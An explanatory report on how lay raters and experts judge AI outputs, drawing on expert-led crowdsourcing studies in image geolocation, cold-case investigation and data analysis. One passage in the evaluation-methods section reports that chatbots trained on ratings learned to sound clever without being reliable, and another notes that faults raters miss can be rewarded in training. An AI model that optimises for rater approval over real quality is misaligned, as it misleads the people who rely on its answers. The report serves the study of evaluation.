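# Lay raters and expert reviewers in judging AI outputs: what carries over from expert-led crowdsourcing

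## Background: who judges AI outputs, and the two jobs in judging them

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce many answers that can't be marked with an answer key. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable test for whether a legal memo is persuasive or a reply to a grieving person is kind, so developers ask people to judge. Some are lay raters, who have no professional training in the subject. They may be crowd workers, who take short paid jobs through an online platform, or ordinary users of the service. Others are expert reviewers, such as lawyers or doctors, who have that training and whose time costs far more.

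Researchers who study criminal investigation and journalism have tried to combine experts and novices in what they call expert-led crowdsourcing. Experts frame a task, a crowd of novices looks for leads, and the experts decide which leads are sound. Whether the same division of work would help people find faults in AI outputs depends on what each group notices and on the consequences of its mistakes.

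### Ways of collecting judgements

The simplest task for a rater is to choose the better of two answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Sixteen annotators compared pairs of AI-written reports without knowing which model had produced them. They had to choose one, with no ties, and give their main reason in one to three sentences. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. To join, annotators had to match at least 80% of a set of reference choices. According to the guidelines, this test was meant to align how people read the instructions, not their tastes. Even so, a rater who regularly sees something the others do not is likely to fail the test or be outvoted.

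Ordinary users make the same kind of choice on Arena, a public website that ranks models by blind votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab uses it. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cautions that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability. The votes are also noisy. In the first week of September 2026, the top two models were two points apart, within the margin of error, after about 27,000 votes for one and 72,000 for the other.

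Raters can also give each answer a score. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), crowd workers earning about $15 an hour made 31,250 judgements, rating answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 5 and comparing them in pairs. A score alone doesn't show what was wrong with an answer, so many developers now break quality down into evaluation criteria, written statements that an answer must satisfy. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 described this work at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal, with one task taking hours. According to the article, the industry turned to such lists because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but not reliable enough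 to use.

Scoring against criteria also has a weakness. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, both by scoring it against criteria and by choosing between pairs. The researchers had prompted one model to write each piece at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Pairwise choices recovered that order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). Scores against criteria had a correlation of only 0.150 and took more than twice as long. The pairwise ranking was good because it pooled many choices. In a single choice, attorneys preferred the better piece only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. "Better" here means whatever the prompts varied, and another set of criteria might have captured it. But Yang and colleagues also point to a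 general limit. A list of criteria directs attention to what its writer thought of beforehand, so scorers don't deduct for faults the writer did not foresee.

Free-text objections, in which raters state why an answer is wrong, harmful or unsuitable, can catch such faults. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a survey in which experts see three answers side by side, pick a favourite and write down strengths and shortcomings, in under five minutes per question. The experts also say how far each question falls within their own field, so that the researchers can weigh their opinions accordingly. However, somebody has to read the objections and work out which are justified.

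All these methods start from answers a model has already given. Testers can instead ask a model awkward questions until it fails. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) lists this among the less common uses of crowds, who can look for a model's "blind spots" and sort its failures into types.

Developers use the results in training, in testing and in deciding whether a model is ready for release. In training, they typically turn many pairwise choices into a reward signal, a number that estimates how much people would like an answer, and adjust the model to increase it. They can build the reward from criteria instead. In testing, they use the same choices and criteria to rank finished models, often with an LLM judge (a model that scores other models' answers) in place of people. A fault that raters overlook can therefore pass a test, and training may also reward it.

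### Exploration and verification

Suppose a cook is about to print a family recipe book. Twenty friends read the draft and mark anything that looks wrong, and a professional editor then reviews the marks. The draft contains ten real errors. The friends mark 60 places, of which eight are real errors and 52 are false alarms. Their recall, the share of real errors they find, is 80%.

The friends are doing exploration, which means producing candidates for the editor to check. Their false alarms take her a minute each, less than an hour in total, but the two errors they missed go to print because nobody looks at those lines again. So it makes sense for the friends to mark freely, and even to pass on a line that only one of them doubts (the one-yes rule). The editor is doing verification, which means deciding which candidates are correct. She has reason to be strict, because accepting a mistaken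 correction can ruin a good recipe by changing a teaspoon of salt to a tablespoon. But each time she rejects a mark that was right, an error the friends had caught stays in the recipe.

Crowd work has long followed this pattern. *In Search of Ambiguity* cites Find-Fix-Verify, a procedure for editing text in which one group of workers first points out passages that need attention. The paper adds that people without expertise can search only for something broadly recognisable. Any lay reader would notice the mistake in "bake for 400 minutes", but few would know that a boiling time for preserved beans is too short to make them safe. AI answers contain both kinds of fault, and lay raters would need help with the second kind, which experiments in scalable oversight try to provide.

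One reason to involve lay people, even though experts recognise more, is that they cost less. Another is that experience can narrow a search. A member of the cold-case unit in Charlotte, North Carolina, told the National Institute of Justice that over time "you develop blinders", so that when a wife is killed, everyone suspects the husband. The unit brought in outsiders, including a bank analyst and an estate agent, to reread old murder files. In a research proposal, *Designing for Collaborative Sensemaking*, Goyal (2015) made the more general argument that experts know more but may be biased, while untrained people offer unconventional views but need direction. A system that combines them should therefore widen the range of possibilities before narrowing it. Goyal had not yet tested such a system with a mixed crowd, and it is unclear from the Charlotte account whether the outsiders solved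 anything that detectives alone would have missed.

### Two senses of expert crowdsourcing

The phrase "expert crowdsourcing" has two meanings, and little of the research on one applies to the other. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues used it in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014) to mean hiring a crowd of experts. Their software recruited designers, programmers and other specialists from an online job market, often three to six at a time, and passed work from one to the next. Mercor's business is a much larger version of this. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, claims a network of more than five million experts.

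Expert-led crowdsourcing puts a few experts in charge of many novices. *Supporting and Transforming High-Stakes Investigations with Expert-Led Crowdsourcing*, a 2022 dissertation, developed the framework from the premise that experts are short of time and attention, while novice crowds grow easily but lack skill and can turn into vigilantes. The model case is an October 2019 event in Seattle, which Venkatagiri, Gautam and Luther observed for *CrowdSolve* (2021). More than 250 true-crime enthusiasts spent four days on two unsolved murders. Experts supplied the case files, trained the crowd, told it what to focus on and drew the final conclusions themselves. Crowds without such supervision have done damage, for instance by naming the wrong people after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

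The two jobs are not always so separate. *OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024) trained 30 students for a semester to help journalists, police and human rights investigators search public online sources, and the students did verification as well as discovery. The professionals called the sessions productive. Both studies rely on observation and participants' accounts, and neither ran the same investigation with experts alone.

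### Measuring agreement

Studies that compare raters usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent raters' scores for the same items match, beyond what chance would produce. Two statistics for measuring it are common.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from some raters being harsher than others and from inconsistent scoring. Krippendorff's alpha divides the average squared gap between raters on the same answer by the average squared gap that would appear if all the scores were shuffled among the answers, then subtracts the result from 1. Alpha can also handle missing ratings and, with a different measure of the gap, categories. In the invented examples below, two raters score four answers from 1 to 5.

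| Pattern | Rater A | Rater B | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated scores | 3, 5, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Opposed scores | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| Nearly all high | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4, 5 | −0.20 | −0.17 |

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. A negative value means less than chance. Where the scores are opposed, the raters differ by four points on every answer, a squared gap of 16. Shuffling would give about 9.14, and 1 minus 16/9.14 is −0.75. (The ICC is in its simplest, one-way form; the two columns differ because alpha corrects for the small number of scores.)

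In the last row of the table, the raters never differ by more than one point, yet both statistics are negative because the answers hardly differ and there is little for the raters to agree about. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of AI advice for new mothers, reports poor agreement on correctness and safety and attributes it partly to nearly all the answers scoring high. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two evaluators agreed on every diagnosis, but kappa, a related statistic, could not be calculated because every answer fell into the same category. A low or negative statistic doesn't by itself show that raters hold opposite views, so the raw scores need checking too.

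Experts often disagree, however. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three evaluators rated advice on cancer treatment. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single evaluator ranged from 0.01 to 0.34, depending on the system and the quality they were rating. Differences between evaluators made up 15% to 45% of the variation in scores.

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable. If one rater's reliability is r, the mean of k raters has a reliability of about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, a study of answers about diabetic kidney disease, the ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the mean of five, which matches the formula. The higher figure applies only to the average; individual raters are no more consistent. Averaging can even do harm in exploration.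 If four raters give an answer 5 and the fifth gives it 1 because she has spotted a dangerous dose, the mean of 4.2 hides the problem she found.

High agreement also doesn't prove that raters are right. Yang and colleagues note that raters may all be responding to surface features that are only loosely related to quality.

### What would count as an improvement

For every case, the question is whether adding lay raters finds more real faults than experts alone would at the same cost, and how many false alarms and expert hours that involves.

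In an invented example, a project has $1,000 to spend on finding serious faults in AI answers. Crowd workers cost $15 an hour and experts cost $125, the lower of the two rates at which *JudgmentBench* valued its attorneys' time (the higher was $1,000). Everyone reads ten answers an hour, one answer in 20 has a serious fault, and experts recognise every fault they see. Experts working alone can read 80 answers and will find four faults. Alternatively, $480 buys 32 hours of crowd work, enough to read 320 answers containing 16 faults. If the crowd workers catch 60% of the faults and wrongly flag 10% of the sound answers, they pass on about 40 answers. An expert checks those in four hours, for $500, and confirms about ten faults.

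This advantage depends heavily on how accurate the crowd workers are. If they catch only 20% of the faults, the total drops to about three. If they catch 60% but also flag half of the sound answers, the expert receives about 160 flags, has time to check only 40, and finds two or three faults. The assumption about experts matters just as much. An expert whose training leads her to dismiss a certain kind of complaint will reject true flags, which will then be recorded as false alarms.

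Few studies are designed to produce such numbers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of 71 studies in health care, found that 56 used clinicians alone and only nine mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or researchers. Forty-seven of the studies had five or fewer evaluators, and only 12 assessed whether an answer could cause harm.

Much more often, researchers ask both groups to score the same answers and report that the scores differ. Lay raters who mark an answer down may have seen a real fault or misunderstood the subject, and the gap between the two averages doesn't show which. Researchers would need to check independently who was right, then count how many of the lay raters' correct objections the experts would have missed.

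## Searching satellite images: the crowd narrows the area and the expert confirms the place

Journalists and human rights investigators often have to establish where a photo or video was taken (geolocation), for instance to check whether a video of an air strike comes from the city named in the caption. If street signs, shop names and landmarks don't settle it, they compare the picture with satellite images of the whole area, which can take hours or days. Researchers at Virginia Tech built software that shares this search with a crowd. They tested the crowd's part in controlled experiments and then watched experts use the whole workflow, but they didn't compare the workflow with experts searching alone.

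### From photograph to heatmap

*GroundTruth* (Kohler, Purviance and Luther, 2017) describes software of the same name. The expert first draws the scene in the photograph as it would look from above, including roads, building outlines and anything else that should be visible from the air. Turning a street-level view into an aerial one takes practice, and novices do it badly, so the drawing spares them the hardest part of the task. The expert then estimates the drawn area's width in metres and marks a rectangle on a satellite map for the crowd to search.

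The software divides the rectangle into cells as wide as the drawing and gives them to workers in blocks of 16. In pilot tests, workers who saw only one cell did poorly because they lacked context. The workers come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work website. They see the drawing, but not the photograph, next to one cell at a time and click "Yes / Maybe" or "No".

Three workers judge every cell, and their answers appear on the expert's map as a heatmap. A cell turns red if all three said no. Otherwise its colour shows how many said yes, with dark green meaning all three did. The expert usually goes to the dark green cells first, zooms in on each one, and either excludes it or declares a match. She can also search on her own while the answers come in, and hide the colours.

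### The crowd's part on its own

Kohler, Purviance and Luther, in *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing* (2017), ran two experiments with 1,080 workers in all. Each worker judged 16 cells in Brasília, Charlotte or Los Angeles, and exactly one of the 16 was correct. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to groups of three and applied the one-yes rule, so a group flagged a cell if any member said yes. Majority voting had worked less well in pilot tests.

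The first experiment varied the detail in the drawing. With a medium drawing, which showed roads, road markings and the outlines of buildings, 98.3% of groups flagged the correct cell, and groups flagged an average of 42.3% of the wrong cells. With drawings that showed only roads, and with drawings that showed everything down to the trees, 91.7% of groups flagged the correct cell. Groups also flagged more of the wrong cells with these drawings, at 64.1% and 50.8% respectively. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

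The second experiment compared the drawing with the photograph itself.

| What workers saw | Groups that flagged the correct cell | Wrong cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 98.3% | 51.3% |
| Drawing and photograph | 90.0% | 48.0% |
| Photograph only | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Each row covers 60 groups, and 59 of them found the place with the drawing alone. The gap between the drawing and the photograph was statistically significant, while false alarms hardly changed. Workers who had both the drawing and the photograph spent 72% of their time on the photograph, which was less useful.

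No expert took part in either experiment. A member of the research team made the drawings by looking at satellite images of the correct places, which a real investigator could not do. The 98.3% is therefore close to the best a crowd could achieve with this method.

### The arithmetic of the one-yes rule

If each worker independently says yes to the correct cell with probability p, the chance that at least one of the three does, and so the group flags it, is 1 − (1 − p)³. A group rate of 0.983 then implies that p is about 0.74. For wrong cells, the group rate of 0.513 implies about 0.21. With the photograph alone, the two individual rates would be about 0.40 and 0.19. By this estimate, the drawing nearly doubled a worker's chance of recognising the place.

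From 0.74 and 0.21 one can work out how other rules would have performed on the same 16 cells.

| Cell goes to the expert if | Correct cell kept | Wrong cells kept | Cells to check, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, alone, says yes | 74% | 21% | 3.9 |
| At least one of three says yes | 98% | 51% | 8.7 |
| At least two of three say yes | 84% | 12% | 2.6 |
| All three say yes | 41% | 1% | 0.6 |

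A majority rule would reduce the expert's work from 8.7 cells to 2.6, but it would miss the target about 16% of the time. The one-yes rule requires about 41 extra checks for each additional target it finds. At half a minute per cell, that is around 20 minutes of an expert's time, which is worthwhile if the photograph is evidence of a war crime but would not be if each check took a day.

The heatmap further reduces the number of cells the expert has to check under this rule, because she can start with those that have three yeses, move on to those with two and then one, and stop when she finds the match. If the workers were independent and she always recognised the match when she saw it, she would check about 2.2 cells on average and find the target 98% of the time.

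Adding workers improves the rule only up to a point. Ten workers per cell would almost never miss the target, but they would also flag about 91% of the wrong cells, leaving the expert nearly the whole area to search.

### GroundTruth with working investigators

*GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019) tested a later version of the software with 11 experts and 567 crowd workers. The experts included journalists, intelligence analysts and a police investigator. Each chose a street-level photograph, spent up to ten minutes drawing it, and had 30 minutes to find the place it showed in an area of 144 to 288 cells. The area contained the place in ten of the 11 sessions.

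The crowds took about 13 minutes on average to cover an area and ruled out 43% of it, at a cost of roughly $60 to $120 per search. They kept the correct cell in only seven of the ten sessions. Ten sessions is a small sample, but if the true rate were still 98.3%, three or more misses would occur in only about one in 2,000 sets of ten.

The drawings are the most likely reason. One reporter drew features that were in neither the photograph nor the satellite image, and all three workers rejected the correct cell. The police investigator was looking for a spot in central Dubai and labelled two rectangles as high-rise buildings, but the city has nearly 200 skyscrapers. His crowd kept the correct cell but could rule out only 30% of the area. He described the problem as "crap in equals crap out" and blamed his drawing.

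Six of the ten experts chose the correct cell, but it is hard to tell how much the crowd contributed. Four of them found the place before the workers had finished judging that cell, and the reporter found it even though his crowd had rejected it. Only the Dubai expert settled on the right cell after the crowd had flagged it. Venkatagiri and colleagues credit the crowd's feedback in four sessions, but according to their own session records, two of those experts chose cells one and two away from the correct one, and a third was the reporter. In a later overview, *Solving AI's last-mile problem with crowd-augmented expert work*, Luther writes that crowds and experts together located the photograph in all but one case. This counts a session as a success if either the crowd or the expert was right.

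The crowd may still have saved time by ruling places out, which several experts named as its most useful contribution. The study had no sessions in which experts searched alone, so the amount of any time saved is unknown. The researchers had judged such a comparison infeasible because the experts had so little time.

The experts also made mistakes in verification. An intelligence analyst inspected the correct cell, which all three workers had flagged, and excluded it because the angle of the satellite image made some features look wrong. He then picked a cell 700 metres away that all three had also flagged. In the 11th session, the researchers deliberately gave the expert an area that did not contain the place, and he declared a match after six minutes. The researchers had told experts in the instructions that the place was inside the area, which may have made him readier to accept a lookalike.

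Experts who rely on the crowd can also repeat its mistakes. In an earlier trial with four experts, Kohler and colleagues found that the most successful was a journalist who trusted the crowd completely. "I didn't spend any time looking in the areas that were red," she said, and she located all three of her photographs. In three of the ten later sessions, an expert who skipped the red areas would have missed the place. Some of the later experts hid the colours for a while so that the crowd's opinion would not bias their own.

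Time pressure also limits the method outside the laboratory. Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and Luther (2019), in *Designing for Coordinated Action*, gave the software to three professional investigators. One, who worked on a breaking-news desk, sometimes had only 15 to 30 minutes to verify a picture, barely longer than a crowd needs to search one area. All three rarely asked crowds for help in their normal work.

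### When raters make the same mistake

The calculations above treat the three workers as independent, but all three look at the same drawing and the same satellite image. If either the drawing or the image is misleading, the workers are likely to make mistakes together, known as correlated errors.

Suppose that one drawing in ten is so bad that every worker rejects the correct cell, and that the other nine work as in the experiment. A single worker would then recognise the place about 67% of the time. The formula for independent workers predicts that a group of three would flag it 96% of the time, but they would actually flag it 88% of the time. Hiring more people would hardly help, because no crowd could get above 90%.

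The published results suggest that the workers tended to make the same errors. If their errors had been independent, the correct cell would have received the most yeses, or tied for the most, in about 81% of the groups that flagged it. Kohler and colleagues found that this happened in only 57.6% of them in the experiment with the drawing alone. Wrong cells that resembled the drawing probably attracted several yeses. The GroundTruth sessions also suggest shared errors. If errors had been independent, about 3% of the flagged cells would have had three yeses, but the average was 12%. Nearly all of those cells were wrong, since each area contained only one correct cell.

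The estimates in the table of rules are therefore rough. If the workers tended to answer alike, each must have been more likely to say yes than the estimates of 0.74 for targets and 0.21 for wrong cells, and the choice of rule mattered less. If all three always gave the same answer, every rule would keep 98% of the targets and 51% of the wrong cells. The heatmap would also be a less reliable guide than the figure of 2.2 cells implies, because dark green cells would often be only convincing lookalikes.

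Correlated errors matter even more if LLM judges replace the human crowd. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated that a panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6.

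The most important result for the one-yes rule is that none of the nine models gave the reference answer on 51 of the 1,000 items, which left no dissenting vote to pass on to an expert. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent shared errors, as the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The nine models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ten models with publicly available weights. Even when all ten agreed, they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

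Human raters appear to judge more independently of one another than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human figure is only approximate because it assumes that raters are interchangeable. Still, it suggests that a human crowd could catch some faults that every model in a panel misses. However, these raters judged everyday sentences without a drawing to guide them, and a shared instruction might make their errors more alike.

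### What the method needs, and which AI outputs provide it

In this task the expert can usually check a flagged cell in seconds, and she can show novices what to look for. *Crowdsourcing the Unknown* (Lin, Huynh and colleagues, 2014) describes a search for the tomb of Genghis Khan that had neither advantage. Nobody knows what the tomb looks like, so the researchers could not give their volunteers a drawing. They asked more than 10,000 people to mark roads, rivers, modern buildings and possible ancient structures in satellite images of 6,000 square kilometres of Mongolia. About 83% of the marks for modern buildings fell where other volunteers had marked the same thing, compared with 36% of the marks for ancient structures.

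Because checking a candidate meant travelling to it on foot or on horseback, Lin and colleagues did the opposite of the one-yes rule and ranked places by how densely the marks clustered. An expedition visited 100 of the highest-ranked places and confirmed 55 archaeological or cultural sites, including Bronze Age burial mounds. The team did not report finding the tomb. If only one volunteer had marked it, the place would have ranked low. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses anything honest outliers might have contributed.

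Some AI outputs closely resemble the photograph search. Chatbots now guess where a picture was taken, and the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025 to compare how well they do it, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. An investigator can check a chatbot's guess against satellite images, just as she would check a green cell.

Luther proposes the same division of work for AI-generated candidates in general. Software produces a shortlist, a crowd compares the candidates in detail, and an expert decides. In a trial he describes, face recognition suggested names for unknown soldiers in portraits from the American Civil War. Ten experts highlighted distinctive features of the faces, and 300 crowd workers then eliminated 75% of the false matches that looked very similar. Luther does not report how often they eliminated the right man. Confirming a match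 is less certain with portraits than with a map, because two men can look alike and a written record may not survive.

Factual errors in text can meet both conditions if the expert prepares the task well. A lawyer could ask lay raters to look up every court case that a chatbot cites and check that the quoted words appear in it. She could then confirm each reported fabrication in a minute or two, so it would make sense to send her anything that even one rater doubted. Raters could check the figures in a summary against its source document in the same way. As with the grid, raters can divide a long answer into separate claims so that none goes unread.

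The instructions also limit what the raters will find. Raters with a doctor's table of maximum doses can spot a dose that is too high. But they will probably all miss a normal dose that is dangerous for a patient with the kidney disease mentioned in the question, because the table doesn't cover that case. The reporter's drawing has the same problem, and adding raters who use the same table won't solve it. Leaving some raters without the table would make the group's errors more varied but also lead to more false alarms.

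The method works poorly where experts cannot settle a flag quickly. If a rater objects that a legal memo is unconvincing or that a reply to a grieving person is cold, two competent experts may disagree about whether the objection is right. They then have to discuss each flag, and sending them every doubt raised by a single rater could soon use up their time. The crowd at CrowdSolve faced this difficulty with unsolved murders, where nobody could draw the answer in advance or quickly confirm a theory.

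## Open-ended analysis: crowds propose explanations and analysts or detectives sort them

The photograph search had only one right answer, but many questions can have more than one. If unemployment falls in one city while it rises in the rest of the country, there may be several causes. Novices can suggest possible explanations, and the expert then has to judge which are believable, which are new to her and which deserve more work.

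Researchers have studied this arrangement in data analysis and in criminal and journalistic investigations. The data-analysis experiments measured how well crowds suggest and organise explanations. In the studies of investigations, experts and crowds worked together, but the studies did not compare their results with those of experts working alone.

### Explaining charts

*Strategies for Crowdsourcing Social Data Analysis* (Willett, Heer and Agrawala, 2012) presents a workflow for data analysis. An analyst, such as a journalist with employment figures for several hundred cities, picks out charts that show something unusual and posts each one as a small paid task. Workers suggest explanations for the pattern and link to web pages that support them. Other workers score each explanation from 0 to 5 on how clear and specific it is and whether it answers the question. The analyst then decides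 which explanations to pursue.

When the researchers asked only why a chart was interesting, workers often guessed or gave vague or irrelevant answers. Asking about a particular feature, such as a peak or a sudden drop, raised the quality of explanations by 69% to 236%, depending on the question. The researchers also showed workers good examples and had them find references, read values off the chart and mark the feature they were explaining. All these techniques together raised quality by 28% for workers in the United States and by 196% for workers elsewhere. Collecting explanations in rounds, so that later workers could see earlier suggestions, made the explanations more varied.

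Across 16 datasets, the crowds wrote 910 explanations, and the researchers counted 63% of them as high quality. Those explanations could still be wrong, since an explanation can be clear, specific and relevant to the chart without being true.

### Grouping duplicates and tracing sources

This workflow leaves the analyst with a lot to read, partly because workers who answer separately often give the same explanation. The following year, Willett, Ginosar and colleagues extended it in *Identifying Redundancy and Exposing Provenance in Crowdsourced Data Analysis* so that the crowd also helps sort the explanations. In their test, 93 workers wrote 156 explanations for 12 charts about employment, universities and food prices. At 13 explanations per chart, a journalist with 300 charts would have 3,900 to read.

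Recognising duplicate explanations takes some understanding. In one example, four explanations of job growth in El Paso mention a new medical complex, a medical centre at the university, construction on the campus and new campus buildings. Someone comparing them in pairs would probably make one group about medicine and another about construction, but someone who sees all four may realise that they describe the same hospital project.

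The system therefore shows ten workers all the explanations for a chart, and each worker gives duplicates the same colour. For every pair of explanations, the system calculates the share of workers who grouped the two together. It scores each worker by adding up those shares for the pairs they grouped, then uses the grouping from the worker with the highest score.

This scoring favours large groups. Suppose two workers group explanations A and B together and leave C on its own, while a third groups all three. The pair A–B has a share of 1, and A–C and B–C have one third each. The first two workers score 1 and the third scores about 1.67, so the system chooses the third worker's grouping even though the other two disagreed with it. Willett and colleagues guarded against the worst cases by planting an explanation that had no duplicate and discarding the work of anyone who grouped it with another.

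With that safeguard, the method worked well. Three of the researchers also grouped the explanations, and the team scored the crowd's groupings from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the researchers' groupings. The chosen groupings averaged 0.86, slightly higher than the researchers' agreement with one another (0.84). The average worker scored 0.73. Leaving everything ungrouped would have scored 0.68, because many explanations had no duplicate. At 20 cents a task, the groupings for all 12 charts cost $24.

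The system also records where an explanation came from. Workers search the web in a browser built into the task, which logs the pages they visit and lets them highlight the passage they relied on. Other workers then judge whether the explanation copies or paraphrases its source. In a test on 20 explanations, the majority of five workers agreed with the researchers 15 times. In the other five cases, the workers failed to recognise a paraphrase. About 60% of the explanations in the larger sample were copies or paraphrases, which suggests that the 20 included roughly 12 and that the workers missed five of them.

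These labels affect which explanations an analyst believes. Willett and colleagues treat an explanation as more plausible if several workers propose it or if it closely follows a reputable source, and as less plausible if the worker adds their own ideas. This is a sensible default for anonymous workers who may know little about the subject, but it counts against a resident of El Paso who knows why the jobs came and can't find a web page to cite. The analyst can also filter explanations by score and frequency, and so may miss a correct one that only one person proposed. How often this would happen is unknown, because the researchers did not check which explanations were true or report testing the interface with working analysts.

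### Leads for detectives and reporters

At CrowdSolve, the Seattle event where amateurs studied two unsolved cases, the preparation took experts and organisers much more work than a ten-minute drawing. One organiser spent 350 to 400 hours putting the police files in order. Retired US marshals, a forensic scientist and other specialists taught the crowd about autopsies, witness statements and crime scenes. They then gave teams of eight to ten people specific questions, such as what a set of photographs suggested about the victim's plans for the weekend.

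The police hoped that new readers would notice something the detectives had missed. A retired detective who helped run the event told Venkatagiri and colleagues that experts get "tunnel vision" too. The lead detective on both cases said that some ideas from attendees and visiting experts were new to him. The most concrete came from an attendee who pointed out that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police keep a database of vehicle paint, so a flake of paint from the evidence might reveal a car's make and model. The detective planned to follow this up.

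The value of the leads is unclear. Venkatagiri and colleagues do not report whether the paint helped the investigation, and both cases were still unsolved when they published their study in 2021. Many of the people they interviewed also had reasons to be positive. The company behind the event sold tickets for $329 to $799 and paid the experts. It also reported that its written summary of the crowd's ideas had caused "quite a bit of enthusiasm" among the detectives.

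That summary ranked possible culprits and next steps by how many attendees supported them, which works against the purpose of inviting a crowd. If 90 people suspect the same man, the detective has probably considered him already. One attendee suggested the paint database, and ranking by popularity could easily have put it near the bottom.

Other good ideas may never have reached the detective. In the group sessions, about 75 people in ten teams competed for the experts' attention, often to ask the same questions. The organisers had no system for collecting ideas until the last day, by which time some attendees had left. Some people also avoided asking about one victim's drug use because the families were in the room, although relatives of the other victim said they preferred direct questions.

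The experts also had to limit what the crowd knew and did. In one of the cases, a man had reportedly confessed and then retracted it. The police restricted what they would share, and the organisers worried that the confession would bias the crowd's ideas, so they added the second case. To prevent leaks that could damage a trial, attendees signed confidentiality agreements and returned their paper files every evening. Many were unsure what software they could use and struggled to keep track of more than 100 pages. Despite warnings against acting on their own, a few visited the place where one victim's body had been found.

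OSINT Research Studios, a semester-long course that trained students to search public online sources, let experts correct the crowd more systematically. In each of five 75-minute sessions, eight teams of students worked for a different professional. The teams entered their findings in a shared spreadsheet, and the professional commented as the findings arrived. For example, a local reporter who wanted information about deer killings in and around a city had to tell the students to avoid trophy pictures, and they eventually adjusted.

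Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted 196 submissions, 112 of which received written comments. The submissions were most clearly useful to a police officer who was looking for traces of a homicide suspect. He asked for pictures and videos of a mountain range, taken within certain dates, that showed people or vehicles. The students didn't need to know who the suspect was, so they could not accuse the wrong person or leak a name. A public appeal for the same material had brought him 15 leads, and the students sent 29 in a single session. He estimated that the same work would have taken one person at least a day.

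But these figures include leads of any quality, and the experts said that only a fraction of the submissions across the sessions were exactly what they wanted. The students had also trained for weeks, and the officer had spent time preparing the session.

An expert's comments make a crowd more efficient, but they also teach it what the expert expects. A student who learns that trophy pictures are useless may hesitate to submit anything else that looks odd. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. An investigative journalist documenting anti-vaccine protests in Europe preferred to receive everything that might be of interest and decide later what was useful. His students sent 71 items in about an hour, and he struggled to respond to them all. He thought he could manage two hours of this but not a full working day.

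The students rated their own submissions for relevance, specificity and verifiability, and these ratings might have helped him choose. Two of the experts considered the ratings fairly accurate. But in every session, the students gave more than half of the submissions full marks on all three, so the ratings could not have shortened the list much.

The value of a submission also depends on whether the expert is exploring or verifying. A fact-checker kept telling the students that their findings matched his own, and one student concluded that his own work had contributed nothing. The matching findings were useful as a second opinion on facts the fact-checker already had, but they gave him no new lead.

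### When no expert checks the steps

All these workflows take up experts' time, so some researchers have tried to do without experts. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018) splits an investigation into five steps, each done by different crowd workers: choosing relevant documents, extracting facts from them, arranging the facts by suspect or place, comparing the candidates, and writing up the winning one. The results of each step go straight to the next group of workers.

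The crowds solved an easy puzzle about a ruined flower bed and a harder one about a murder. They missed the third, which came from a training exercise for intelligence analysts and asked where a group of terrorists would set off a bomb. The correct answer, the New York Stock Exchange, lost the final comparison by one vote to North Bergen, New Jersey, where the group had stored the explosive. Workers in the second step had failed to extract the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the exchange, so the workers who voted never saw it.

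The attack in the puzzle was set for 30 April 2003, the date of a real suicide bombing in Tel Aviv. Two workers separately answered Tel Aviv, and one even named the restaurant. They agreed because they had the same outside knowledge, so an analyst who treated repeated explanations as more plausible would have ranked a wrong answer higher.

In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) used a version of the same puzzle to trace how mistakes spread. They hired 325 workers and tested the pipeline with different amounts of material per worker. Workers did not find the right target in any of the three runs where they relied on earlier workers' results.

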